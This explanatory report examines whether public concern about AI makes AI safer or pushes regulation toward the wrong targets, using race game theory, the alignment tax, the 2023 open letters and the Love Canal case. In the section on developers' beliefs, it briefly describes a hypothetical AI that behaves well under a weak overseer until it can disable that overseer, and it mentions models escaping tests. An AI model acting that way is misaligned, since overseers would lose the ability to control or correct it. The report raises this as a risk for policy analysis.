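# Public concern about AI risk: whether it makes AI safer or aims at the wrong targets

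## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Public concern about AI is the share of people who say that AI poses a serious risk of any kind. Many people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, want that share to grow. They expect worried citizens to make companies and governments coordinate and pay for safety. Others in the field, often just as worried about AI, expect vague public fear to do little good and possibly some damage. The dispute is therefore mostly about what frightened people and their governments do, and much less about how dangerous AI is.

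### The alignment tax

Developers usually have to accept some extra cost, delay or lost performance to make an AI system do what its makers and users intend. This is called the alignment tax. Suppose a company that sells an image generator adds filters to stop people from faking photographs of real people. Building the filters takes staff and some months. The filtered generator also rejects a history teacher's request for a picture of a battlefield, and the teacher moves to a rival product with looser filters. The salaries, the delay and the lost customer are all part of the alignment tax.

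The *Alignment Tax* reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers have long argued, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, a system loses all its performance when it is aligned, which leaves a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. Most people in the field expect something in between.

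In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The training took about nine months the first time and about three once the team had code and data to reuse. He proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a model of similar size without this training, and in a case like that, public concern isn't needed to get the safer product built.

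The difficulty arises when customers prefer the less careful product. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He added that the products also differed in other ways, so the safety measures may not be the reason.

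According to the LessWrong entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways to deal with the tax. Researchers can lower it by finding cheaper methods, or companies and governments can become willing to pay it. Public concern mostly affects the willingness to pay. Leike thought firms in a highly competitive market could not afford a large tax unless somebody enforced the same standards on all of them. Worried voters could help bring about that enforcement. But public concern could go wrong if it puts pressure only on the firm that listens to criticism, raising that firm's tax while its rivals carry on as before.

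### Kinds of worry and kinds of risk

Salience is how much an issue weighs with people against other issues, for instance when they vote. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous but vote based on the price of groceries. When concern is high but salience is low, politicians have little reason to act. Broad alarm is strong concern about AI in general, without a particular system, danger or remedy in mind. Broadly alarmed people want something done about AI but leave others to decide what, rather than making a specific demand, such as having inspectors examine every training run above a certain size.

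Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through its own actions. People also worry about lost jobs, faked videos, biased loan decisions, cheating in schools and the electricity that data centres use. Many measures against these harms do not change catastrophic risk. In the following chapters, a "wrong target" is a use, firm or facility that public pressure restricts even though the restriction does little to reduce catastrophic risk, or increases it. Such a restriction may still be good policy for other reasons.

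On most accounts, much of the catastrophic risk from AI comes from frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The public knows these models through public deployment, when a company makes a system available to customers or to everyone. Internal use, in which the company trains the model, tests it and runs it on its own work, comes before deployment or happens without it. A model can do harm at this stage too, for example if it breaks out of a test or a thief copies it. Most voters have never seen this internal use, and a law that applies only when a company releases a product does not cover it.

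### Why many researchers avoided publicity

Before 2023 a good part of the AI safety field did not want mass attention. Some of the reasoning came from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, to which many safety researchers belonged. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, had become sceptical of mass media. Its example was "earning to give", the idea that some people do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating than by working for a charity. A 15-page philosophy journal article set out the idea with many conditions, but a newspaper presented it as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The post also used a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which making people aware of an idea before they are inclined to like it wins some supporters early but lowers the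 number who might ever be won. None of this was about AI, but the argument for catastrophic AI risk is at least as easy to distort.

A second 2017 essay, *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, advised the movement to delay steps it could not take back, such as becoming openly political or growing large, while it was very unsure of their effects. Contributors to the field's forums applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a researcher who keeps quiet now can still speak later if there is time, but nobody can make the public forget what it has already heard.

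They also feared that clumsy outreach might make the subject look like a hobby for cranks, and that people who had laughed at a bad version of the argument might never listen to a good one. Researchers themselves did not know which policies would help, so they saw little chance that public pressure would favour the right ones. One contributor illustrated the worry about money and attention with a hypothetical example in which twenty people have the skill to judge research proposals. They receive 200 applications, of which 20 are promising. After a wave of publicity they receive 2,000, of which 40 are promising. The number of good proposals has doubled, but their share has fallen from one in ten to one in fifty, so the same twenty people may find fewer of them.

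Another fear was that publicity would lead some people to hear that AI could become immensely powerful, ignore the warnings and start building it. The forums' example was John Carmack, the programmer of the game *Doom*, who had founded a company to build human-level AI. The example was weak because, as another contributor soon pointed out, Carmack's interest seemed to have started with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had tried to hire him.

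The exchange on politicisation was better. One side noted that the Obama administration had cut mercury emissions with little public attention, while carbon dioxide, which everyone had heard of, stayed stuck in party conflict. The other side replied that the causation ran the other way, and that carbon dioxide became famous because no government can limit it without hurting a great many businesses and people. If the reply is right, keeping quiet would have protected AI policy from party conflict only until somebody proposed limits that cost real money.

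Some people at the time found this reluctance to inform the public odd. Campaigners on climate change do not usually hope that the public will stay uninformed, and one commenter argued that political issues at least get funding and study. Professional communicators argued that a single bad article was unlikely to ruin anything, because public warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a dozen books and several widely watched talks had moved opinion very little. Still, reluctance seems to have been the usual position. A post on the effective altruists' forum, *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, described a rough consensus that speaking bluntly to the broader public would cause "social havoc".

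In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, attacked a related part of this consensus in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She wrote that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on even discussing whether to slow AI progress, and went through the reasons people had given her. One was that campaigning would fail and would also alienate the scientists who build AI. She quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that these scientists would come to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Another was that ordinary people could not follow the argument. Grace remembered no trouble explaining the risk to strangers, including a taxi driver in Santiago and a make-up artist who launched into a speech of her own about it. Grace offered these only as anecdotes, but the belief that the public could not be reached does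 not seem to have rested on much testing either.

### 2023 and after

Three months later, the debate over whether to raise concerns about AI publicly was no longer private. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

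The open letter raised broad questions about whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether they should take over all jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but its demand was much narrower. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the pause would affect very few developers and would not affect systems already on the market. In this report's terms, it targeted one part of internal use, the training of frontier models, and left existing public deployment alone. The institute also believed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. The delay would be a form of alignment tax that each firm might accept if the others did.

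The second event of that spring came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence appeal to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The statement proposed no remedy and committed nobody to a delay or an expense, which may help explain how competitors could sign it together.

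The organisers wanted to change what people could say in public, which was close to the opposite of the earlier caution. A preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said it could be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

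Attitudes inside the field shifted quickly. On 31 March one effective altruist had already urged the safety community to seek as much press coverage as it could while the attention lasted, and soon afterwards defended the idea in *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage*. A later LessWrong essay, *The social alignment problem*, claimed that, contrary to an old fear, films like *The Terminator* had not hardened people against the idea of dangerous AI, and that many had left the cinema thinking it would probably happen. But people who accepted the idea did not necessarily rank it above other worries. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS extinction statement. In its study *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more.

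The Future of Life Institute later added public support to its demands. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures, called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". By autumn 2026 most Americans polled wanted AI slowed, and the heads of leading laboratories were also asking for a slower pace.

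### The question

The main question now is whether further general concern about AI would lower catastrophic risk, and through which channel. The public is already worried, so it no longer helps much to ask whether anyone should have told them. Voters might obtain laws that bind every developer. Customers, investors and staff might push a company to change its own conduct. Governments might pay for research or make agreements with each other. Each of these channels can fail separately, and evidence that one works is weak evidence about the others.

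Two further terms help explain how concern turns into action. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change what people believe about the danger. Securitisation means treating an issue as a matter of national survival, so that exceptional measures override ordinary politics. A government that reacts to a warning shot by securitising AI might shut down the most dangerous projects, or it might take them over and speed them up.

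There are four competing views on whether public concern makes AI safer. The most hopeful is that widespread concern gives companies and governments the will to accept the alignment tax together, when none of them could accept it alone. Sceptics of broad alarm reply that the pressure will fall on visible or unpopular uses of AI and on the most careful developers, while frontier models keep running inside the companies that built them. Some sceptics go further and think that alarm can raise the risk by starting a race between states, coming before anyone has a useful remedy to demand, or leading to restrictions that go much too far. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the fourth view, that the field warned about extinction before it had built a broad coalition, and that concern should grow from the everyday harms people already feel.

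## The case that widespread concern helps

Public concern makes AI safer only if it leads a developer to make a sacrifice it could have avoided. The most direct way this can happen is for the developers themselves to become worried, since they read the same news as everyone else and would die in the same catastrophe.

### Developers who believe in the danger

Grace pointed out that almost nobody in the world eats sand, and that this requires no treaty or inspectors because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. If advanced AI were likely to kill the people who build it, well-informed developers would avoid building it for the same reason, and spreading good information might be all the coordination needed. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab heads would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

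The comparison with sand works only if building the system is against the builder's own interest even when nobody else builds it. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and expects the winner to control a world-changing technology may think the risk is worth taking.

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, the researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris disagreed about how much believing in the danger would affect what people do. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety. The host asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Shah said 5% and Shlegeris said 50%.

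Shah later added that his figure assumed gradual progress. If AI improves step by step, weaker systems will fail in strange and visible ways before any system can do permanent damage. He thought that after enough of these failures, almost nobody would still call the worry nonsense. People are fairly risk-averse and would not want to build something that kills them, so many more would work on alignment. He also expected some global coordination, which would give them more time to do that work.

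Shlegeris thought a sudden leap in ability more likely than Shah did, though he still put about 70% on gradual progress. He gave researchers roughly a 30% chance of finding, in time, a method with a very small alignment tax, in which case coordination would hardly matter. Without such a method, somebody would have to accept a large tax. He thought disaster was then very likely, even if progress was gradual, because he doubted that people would coordinate well enough. Shah was, if anything, slightly less hopeful about finding such a method. Much of the gap between their estimates of 5% and 50% must therefore come from how well each expected frightened people to coordinate, a question they left for a later discussion.

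Despite his optimism, Shah advised researchers against raising artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, with governments. When the host asked whether researchers should talk to governments at all, he said they should, but about existing problems, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see online. He thought governments need at least a consensus among experts before they act, and AI researchers did not have one. Raising AGI early would therefore be pointless and might be "poisoning the well for future efforts". He expected most of the persuasion to come from events, so his argument supports concern after a warning shot much better than a campaign before one.

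In a written debate in December 2022, Paul Christiano gave rough estimates of what concern about AI risk might achieve. He expected laboratories to spend between 5% and 50% of their total investment on alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks were significant but subtle, he guessed that concern would delay development by three to six months. In a typical case of serious danger, he expected a delay of one to two years, and he thought institutions and politics would make a longer one difficult. His more pessimistic opponent expected only 1% to 5% of investment to go to alignment but accepted the estimates for delay, attributing much of it to the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were both worried and in the lead.

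The opponent's deeper doubt was whether spending more money would make AI safer. He argued that funders can't easily tell useful alignment research from useless research, or from a company's spending to save face after an accident. The two also disagreed about what would alarm an AI company. Christiano had in mind an experiment in which an AI system behaves well under a weak overseer until it is able to disable the overseer, then does so without any earlier failed attempts. He thought this would convince the leading companies if other tests suggested that their current systems had a real chance of seizing power. His opponent expected people to dismiss it as a laboratory result with no bearing on the system already in use.

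None of these figures came from data. Christiano was also describing the concern of companies that had seen technical evidence, which is quite different from the concern of voters. One of his greatest fears was that everybody would accept the demonstration, find the problem hard to fix, and go ahead after a short delay.

### A game with two laboratories

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates why developers might go ahead even though they believe in the danger. Two laboratories are each about to train a powerful system, and each can spend c on safety measures or skip them. A laboratory that skips them while its rival does not takes an advantage a from the rival, for example by winning its customers. Each laboratory that skips them also adds a probability q of a catastrophe, in which each would lose L. Each believes with probability b that the danger is real.

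A laboratory that skips saves c. It also gains a if its rival pays, or avoids losing a if its rival skips. But its expected loss from catastrophe rises by bqL, so it pays unprompted only if bqL ≥ a + c. If both skip, neither gets an advantage, and each faces an expected loss of 2bqL because it bears the risk from both. (Adding the two risks is accurate enough while q is small.) Both are therefore better off with mutual safety when 2bqL exceeds c, or equivalently when bqL exceeds c/2.

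If c = 10, a = 20 and qL = 100, a laboratory pays for safety unprompted when b is at least 0.30, while both laboratories gain from mutual safety once b is above 0.05. Between these values, both would prefer that both pay, but each skips safety. The table shows one laboratory's payoffs at b = 0.20, when each careless laboratory adds an expected loss of 20.

| | Rival pays for safety | Rival skips |
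|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pays for safety | −10 | −50 |
| Laboratory skips | 0 | −40 |

Skipping is better by 10 whatever the rival does, so both laboratories skip and each ends up with −40 instead of the −10 it would get if both paid. A penalty of 10 on skipping makes the two choices equal, and a larger one makes paying better. If inspectors catch only half of the laboratories that skip, the penalty has to be 20 to have the same effect. Customers could also make the choices equal by avoiding careless firms, which might cut the advantage a from 20 to 10. A change in the laboratories' own beliefs from 0.20 to 0.30 could do the same.

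In this game, b is the laboratory's belief about the danger. Voters who are more worried than the laboratories can still make them take precautions, and a penalty of 30 will persuade even a laboratory that thinks the danger is imaginary. If that laboratory is right, the two laboratories will have wasted 10 each. The penalty must also fall on skipping precautions, because penalizing the careful laboratory would increase the advantage of skipping them.

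### Customers, staff and voters

In most industries, a company that sells dangerous products loses money. Customers can refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it, a bad accident damages the company's reputation, courts can award damages, and regulators can issue fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expected all these pressures to be weaker in AI than in other industries.

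Customers can avoid an unsafe product only if they know it is unsafe. An airline passenger cannot judge the software that flies the plane, and outsiders will find a complex AI model at least as hard to judge. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase, as well as the people who bought the car.

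Almost all the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had never bought the product. The loss L in the game counts only what the laboratory would suffer. If it also counted everyone else's loss, safety would be worthwhile at a belief far below 0.05. Customer pressure seems a poor way to make the laboratory account for those other losses. During internal use there may be no customers, so a boycott would have to target the company's other products.

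Staff are better placed, since they see how the company trains and tests its models. Askell and colleagues noted that employees at technology companies had already shown they cared about the social effects of their work. For most of the analysis, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit, to see how bad things could get. They did not believe this was accurate, and warned that treating companies this way can help make it true. Public concern might have the opposite effect by making it respectable for an engineer to object or resign.

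Voters, unlike customers and staff, can bind every firm at once. A company that wants to be careful may even ask for this. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition, where safeguards cost money and firms faced no liability for omitting them. In the game, a laboratory with b = 0.20 would vote for a penalty of just over 10 on itself and its rival, because the penalty would raise both their payoffs from −40 to −10.

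Grace thought that how little voters and regulators know about AI matters less than people assume if the aim is only to slow it down. Breaking a car takes much less knowledge than making it run, and clumsy rules unintentionally slow whole industries every day. Countries also don't need a world government to adopt similar rules, since they may pass similar laws separately if their people have similar fears. She gave the example of human cloning, a valuable technology that hardly any country pursues, although she knew of no international agreement preventing it.

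Her argument is about speed, and she acknowledged that slower progress is not always safer. Safety research may be most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, in which case it would be better to save any delay until then. Faster progress now might also be smoother and leave less room for one developer to pull far ahead. She thought these considerations could go either way, but she argued that even one extra year is worth a lot, because some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful in that time, and because opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. All of this depends on the clumsy rule slowing dangerous systems as well as harmless ones.

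### Knowing that others are worried

Common knowledge means that people believe something, know that the others believe it too, and know that the others know this. It makes no difference in the game with two laboratories, because a laboratory at b = 0.20 does better by skipping even if it is certain that its rival is just as frightened. Common knowledge can help only if a laboratory's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

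Grace described a game in which two players have ten units each. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so both build, as in an ordinary arms race. Now suppose that if either or both build, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses its original ten units and wins nothing. A player who builds alone can then expect to lose one unit, so each should hold back if the other does. But if the other builds, a player loses ten units by holding back and an expected six by building. Each player should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Even if both are privately convinced of the danger, they will build if each thinks the other is optimistic, but they can stop if each learns what the other thinks.

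With these payoffs, the situation keeps this form when the chance of doom is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% it is an arms race again, and above 90% nobody should build. Few developers think doom is that likely. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. But she stressed that her payoffs were made up, and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe and everything else stays the same, the lower limit drops from 45% to about 8%. So for people who think extinction is much worse than losing the race, even fairly modest fears might be enough to avoid an arms race, provided they know about each other's fears.

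Politicians may be in a similar position, each waiting for others to speak first. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, described such a case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. They still softened their message, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that his or her own worries were much bigger and included AI systems improving themselves until they wipe out humanity, a process that could start within three years.

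Soares concluded that people who fear extinction should say so openly and without embarrassment, because listeners notice shame and take the subject less seriously. He had partly tested this with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Several members of Congress praised it in private, but none had yet been willing to do so in public.

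Some members of Congress agree in private but keep quiet in public, as one would expect if they lack political cover. The first politician to call AI an extinction risk may look foolish, but that becomes less likely as more colleagues say the same. Famous endorsers and polls showing that voters are worried make it easier to speak first. But Soares's evidence for this is thin. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI he approached declined to comment, and the famous people he wrote to without an introduction rarely answered. Endorsing a book is also much less risky than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

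SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, might have tested the advice Soares gave its drafters, which was to talk openly about extinction and ask for rules with real force. The MIRI essay describes the bill as more or less asking AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One drafter took the veto as proof that the advice was bad and that an even milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He argued that opponents of AI regulation, who were talking about competition with China and large firms using the rules to shut out small ones, had evidently not understood that the danger was extinction. He also thought that a bill requesting annual reports looked suspicious if everyone's life was at stake.

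Soares admitted that the episode fitted both readings. A critic of his essay asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but more likely to improve the public conversation. If so, his advice is meant to build common knowledge over the long term, and the fate of a single bill is a poor test of it. The critic also thought that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. On that view, some of the change attributed to plain speaking would really be due to advances in the technology.

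### Stigma

Social norms can coordinate large numbers of people without a law or an agreement. Grace's example was that hardly anybody wears Victorian dress in the street, though many people find it more attractive than modern clothes, because it is not done. She thought a norm could last even if only a few people believed in the reasons for it, as long as the others feared criticism for breaking it. If the public broadly condemned AI progress, this would affect many separate decisions about which job to take or what a laboratory allows.

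A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum developed the idea in a May 2023 essay on a possible moral backlash against AI. He expected anger over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence to combine with the fear of extinction until people saw AI research itself as evil. Talented people would then leave for other work. He thought AI researchers were unusually vulnerable because they were used to admiration and less hardened to criticism than scientists in controversial fields. Investors who already avoid tobacco or weapons would also avoid AI. The stigma would spread to suppliers, so an AI lab might struggle to find a law firm, a bank or a cloud computing provider.

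The essay also put stigma before law, reversing the usual order. After the First World War the public found poison gas horrifying, which the author said made it fairly easy for governments to ban. He thought similar revulsion would make a worldwide agreement on AI possible, because ordinary people would report secret projects to the authorities, and that an agreement would be impossible without it. He hoped for enough stigma to stop AI for a few decades, but not so much that somebody attacked the researchers. It is hard to see who could control it that precisely.

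One reader thought such a broad backlash extremely unlikely because AI covers too many things. This reader expected people to blame the makers of a killer drone or a pornographic chatbot, and respectable companies to join in condemning them. Another pointed out that AI research is easier to hide than nuclear or genetic research, which needs controlled materials or special laboratories. The first objection seems more serious, because a stigma on AI in general would slow frontier models, but one limited to particular offensive products might not. Stigma also drives away the people most bothered by it, which may leave the field to those who care least about the danger.

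### What formal models of AI races add

Askell and colleagues named five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to something in the game with two laboratories. Cooperation is easier if a company gains little by cheating (small a), if it loses little when the other cheats (small a + c), if all lose heavily when everyone cheats (large 2bqL), and if all gain a lot from cooperating. The fifth condition is trust, which has no place in the game because neither laboratory's choice depends on the other's. Alarm can help mainly through the shared loss, and only if the companies come to believe in that loss. They also warned that being first may bring less advantage than people assume, because a company that arrives late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, a is small and the problem shrinks.

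The game has only two players. If there were five, and the advantage from skipping safety alone stayed at 20, each would still adopt safety measures unprompted only from b = 0.30, but all five would gain from mutual safety once b passed 0.02. More laboratories would therefore widen the range of beliefs in which all of them would benefit from mutual safety but none would adopt it unprompted.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a similar result with a more detailed model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as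 bad as a disaster.

In a model of rival teams developing AI, the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams (n), the enmity between them (e), and how much capability counts compared with cutting corners (μ). If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. The teams in this model already know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are and take them anyway, so better information about the danger wouldn't help. Minding each other's success less would help a great deal, and public concern might achieve that if rivals began to see AI as a shared threat.

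Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can do harm. If the two teams with full enmity learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a close race tempts the leader to cut corners. A plain warning about the danger would not have this effect, because it doesn't reveal the teams' abilities, but a campaign that shows off what the newest systems can do might.

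The game also assumes that a catastrophe hurts both laboratories. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a long race over many rounds, careful developers spend more and move more slowly, but only a developer who cuts corners risks disaster. That assumption fits a scandal or a ruinous lawsuit better than a catastrophe. It also means that a developer has to worry about a rival's carelessness only because it helps the rival compete.

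*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk towards a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A comparison of these groups, announced in advance, did not support the expected difference. Players' own early habits, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind did seem to push them towards unsafe choices. Players in a game risk only points or a little money, and nobody else suffers for their mistakes, so the result may not carry over to extinction. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that developers will slow down once they grasp how large the danger is, and suggests that a penalty,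 or a rule that also holds back rivals, might do more.

Laboratories also choose how much to spend on safety, but the game in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) allows only an all-or-nothing choice. The paper, which models a race between two identical players such as the United States and China, lists this among its limitations. It proposes an extension in which each player can invest in safety research, with diminishing returns. Players who invest different amounts then face different risks from their own systems, which may give the more careful player a reason to hurry so that the riskier system does not arrive first.

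Safety research can also help a rival. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, a developer faces an opponent who puts all its effort into speed and none into safety. Half of the developer's safety work also benefits the opponent, and an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. The developer's best choice is to work only on safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because getting the opponent halfway to a safe system is worth more than a chance of coming first. Other plausible numbers give the opposite answer, and Grace's main claim was that intuition is a poor guide to which case applies.

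Finally, each laboratory in the game takes the other's choice as given. People who favour racing between rival states treat that contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game like the one in the table, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, a side that holds back under pressure from its own public makes the other side more likely to hold back, a benefit the table leaves out.

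## The case that broad alarm picks the wrong targets

In the game with two laboratories, the penalty worked because it punished laboratories for skipping safety measures. Voters don't set penalties that precisely. People who are broadly alarmed about AI want something done, and journalists, campaigners and legislators decide what, mostly by thinking of the AI they already know. They think of publicly deployed AI, such as a chatbot on a child's phone or a tool used to fake a video of a candidate, rather than AI used internally.

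*We're Not Ready*, an essay on whether to pause AI development, gives an example of "totally mis-aimed regulation": limits on deploying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with no limits on training them. Under such a law, a laboratory could keep training larger models and using them internally. Customers would lose some products, but the dangers of internal use would remain. The same public concern could instead produce a restriction that the essay views more favorably. It says a US moratorium on training runs above roughly the size of the most advanced models of the time would probably be good, if it had broad public support and lasted until there was a convincing scientific way to bound the risks.

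### How one frightening case becomes a law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers one theory of how vivid examples turn into legislation. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible as more people express it, which leads still more people to express it. Some know little about the matter and sensibly take their neighbours' worry as evidence. Others have private doubts but go along to win approval or avoid blame. Activists, companies and officials who understand the process can try to start it by drawing attention to a well-chosen case.

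The longest example in the article is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls in New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. More than 200 houses went up around it, with a school and a playground on the site. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and the local press began running stories about burnt children and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings in early 1978 but reported that the levels were not threatening.

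That June a resident named Lois Gibbs read the stories and started going door to door. Her neighbours could not measure the danger themselves, so they judged it by how worried everyone else was. The health department cited studies that had found no evidence of leukaemia, but it did not explain its figures. One mother who looked at them burst into tears because she thought they showed why her children were ill. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed to move 25 pregnant women and small children, and the other residents asked why their own health mattered less. The governor, Hugh Carey, was in a close race for re-election, and residents were screaming at him that he was killing their children. That month he agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

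Within days of the federal emergency declaration at Love Canal, scientists began to signal that people were exaggerating the danger, but by then anyone who said so in public risked being seen as part of a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study, not yet peer-reviewed, that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Some residents took two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. A panel appointed by Governor Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings changed nothing. The same year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness, and Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the site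 ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

The EPA was already drafting a law on waste dumps when the story broke. Publicity pushed that draft through Congress ahead of other measures that might have protected people from chemicals. In 1987 Americans still ranked waste sites first among environmental problems, above pesticides, indoor air pollution and the thinning ozone layer. Similarly, a cascade that began with a chatbot harming a child would probably lead to a law about chatbots and children, even if many of its supporters also feared human extinction.

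Love Canal shows that public alarm can go wrong, but not how often it does. Kuran and Sunstein chose the case because it went badly, and admitted that they were using their readers' availability heuristic to persuade them. They also credited such campaigns with overcoming public apathy about neglected problems, and counted the struggle for black civil rights among the movements that show striking examples of cascades. Love Canal, as they tell it, was a small risk that got too much attention, whereas critics of AI alarm fear that attention will go to a small part of a large risk.

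### Fear without probabilities

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) noted that the availability heuristic leads governments to control small, vivid risks too much and large, unfamiliar ones too little. He then argued that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In one experiment he described, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. When the threat was a short, painful electric shock instead, the answers depended far less on the probability.

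Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, reported responses that varied even less with probability. People asked for the same amount of money to accept a 1% chance of a shock as a 100% chance. When experimenters vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, people offered the same amount to remove it even when the risk was ten times as high.

Voters who react this way don't use the information that would direct them to the right target. If one AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance, preventing the second danger is worth a thousand times as much. But if both systems remind voters of the same film scene, voters will demand action on each about as strongly, and legislators will probably restrict whichever is easier to restrict.

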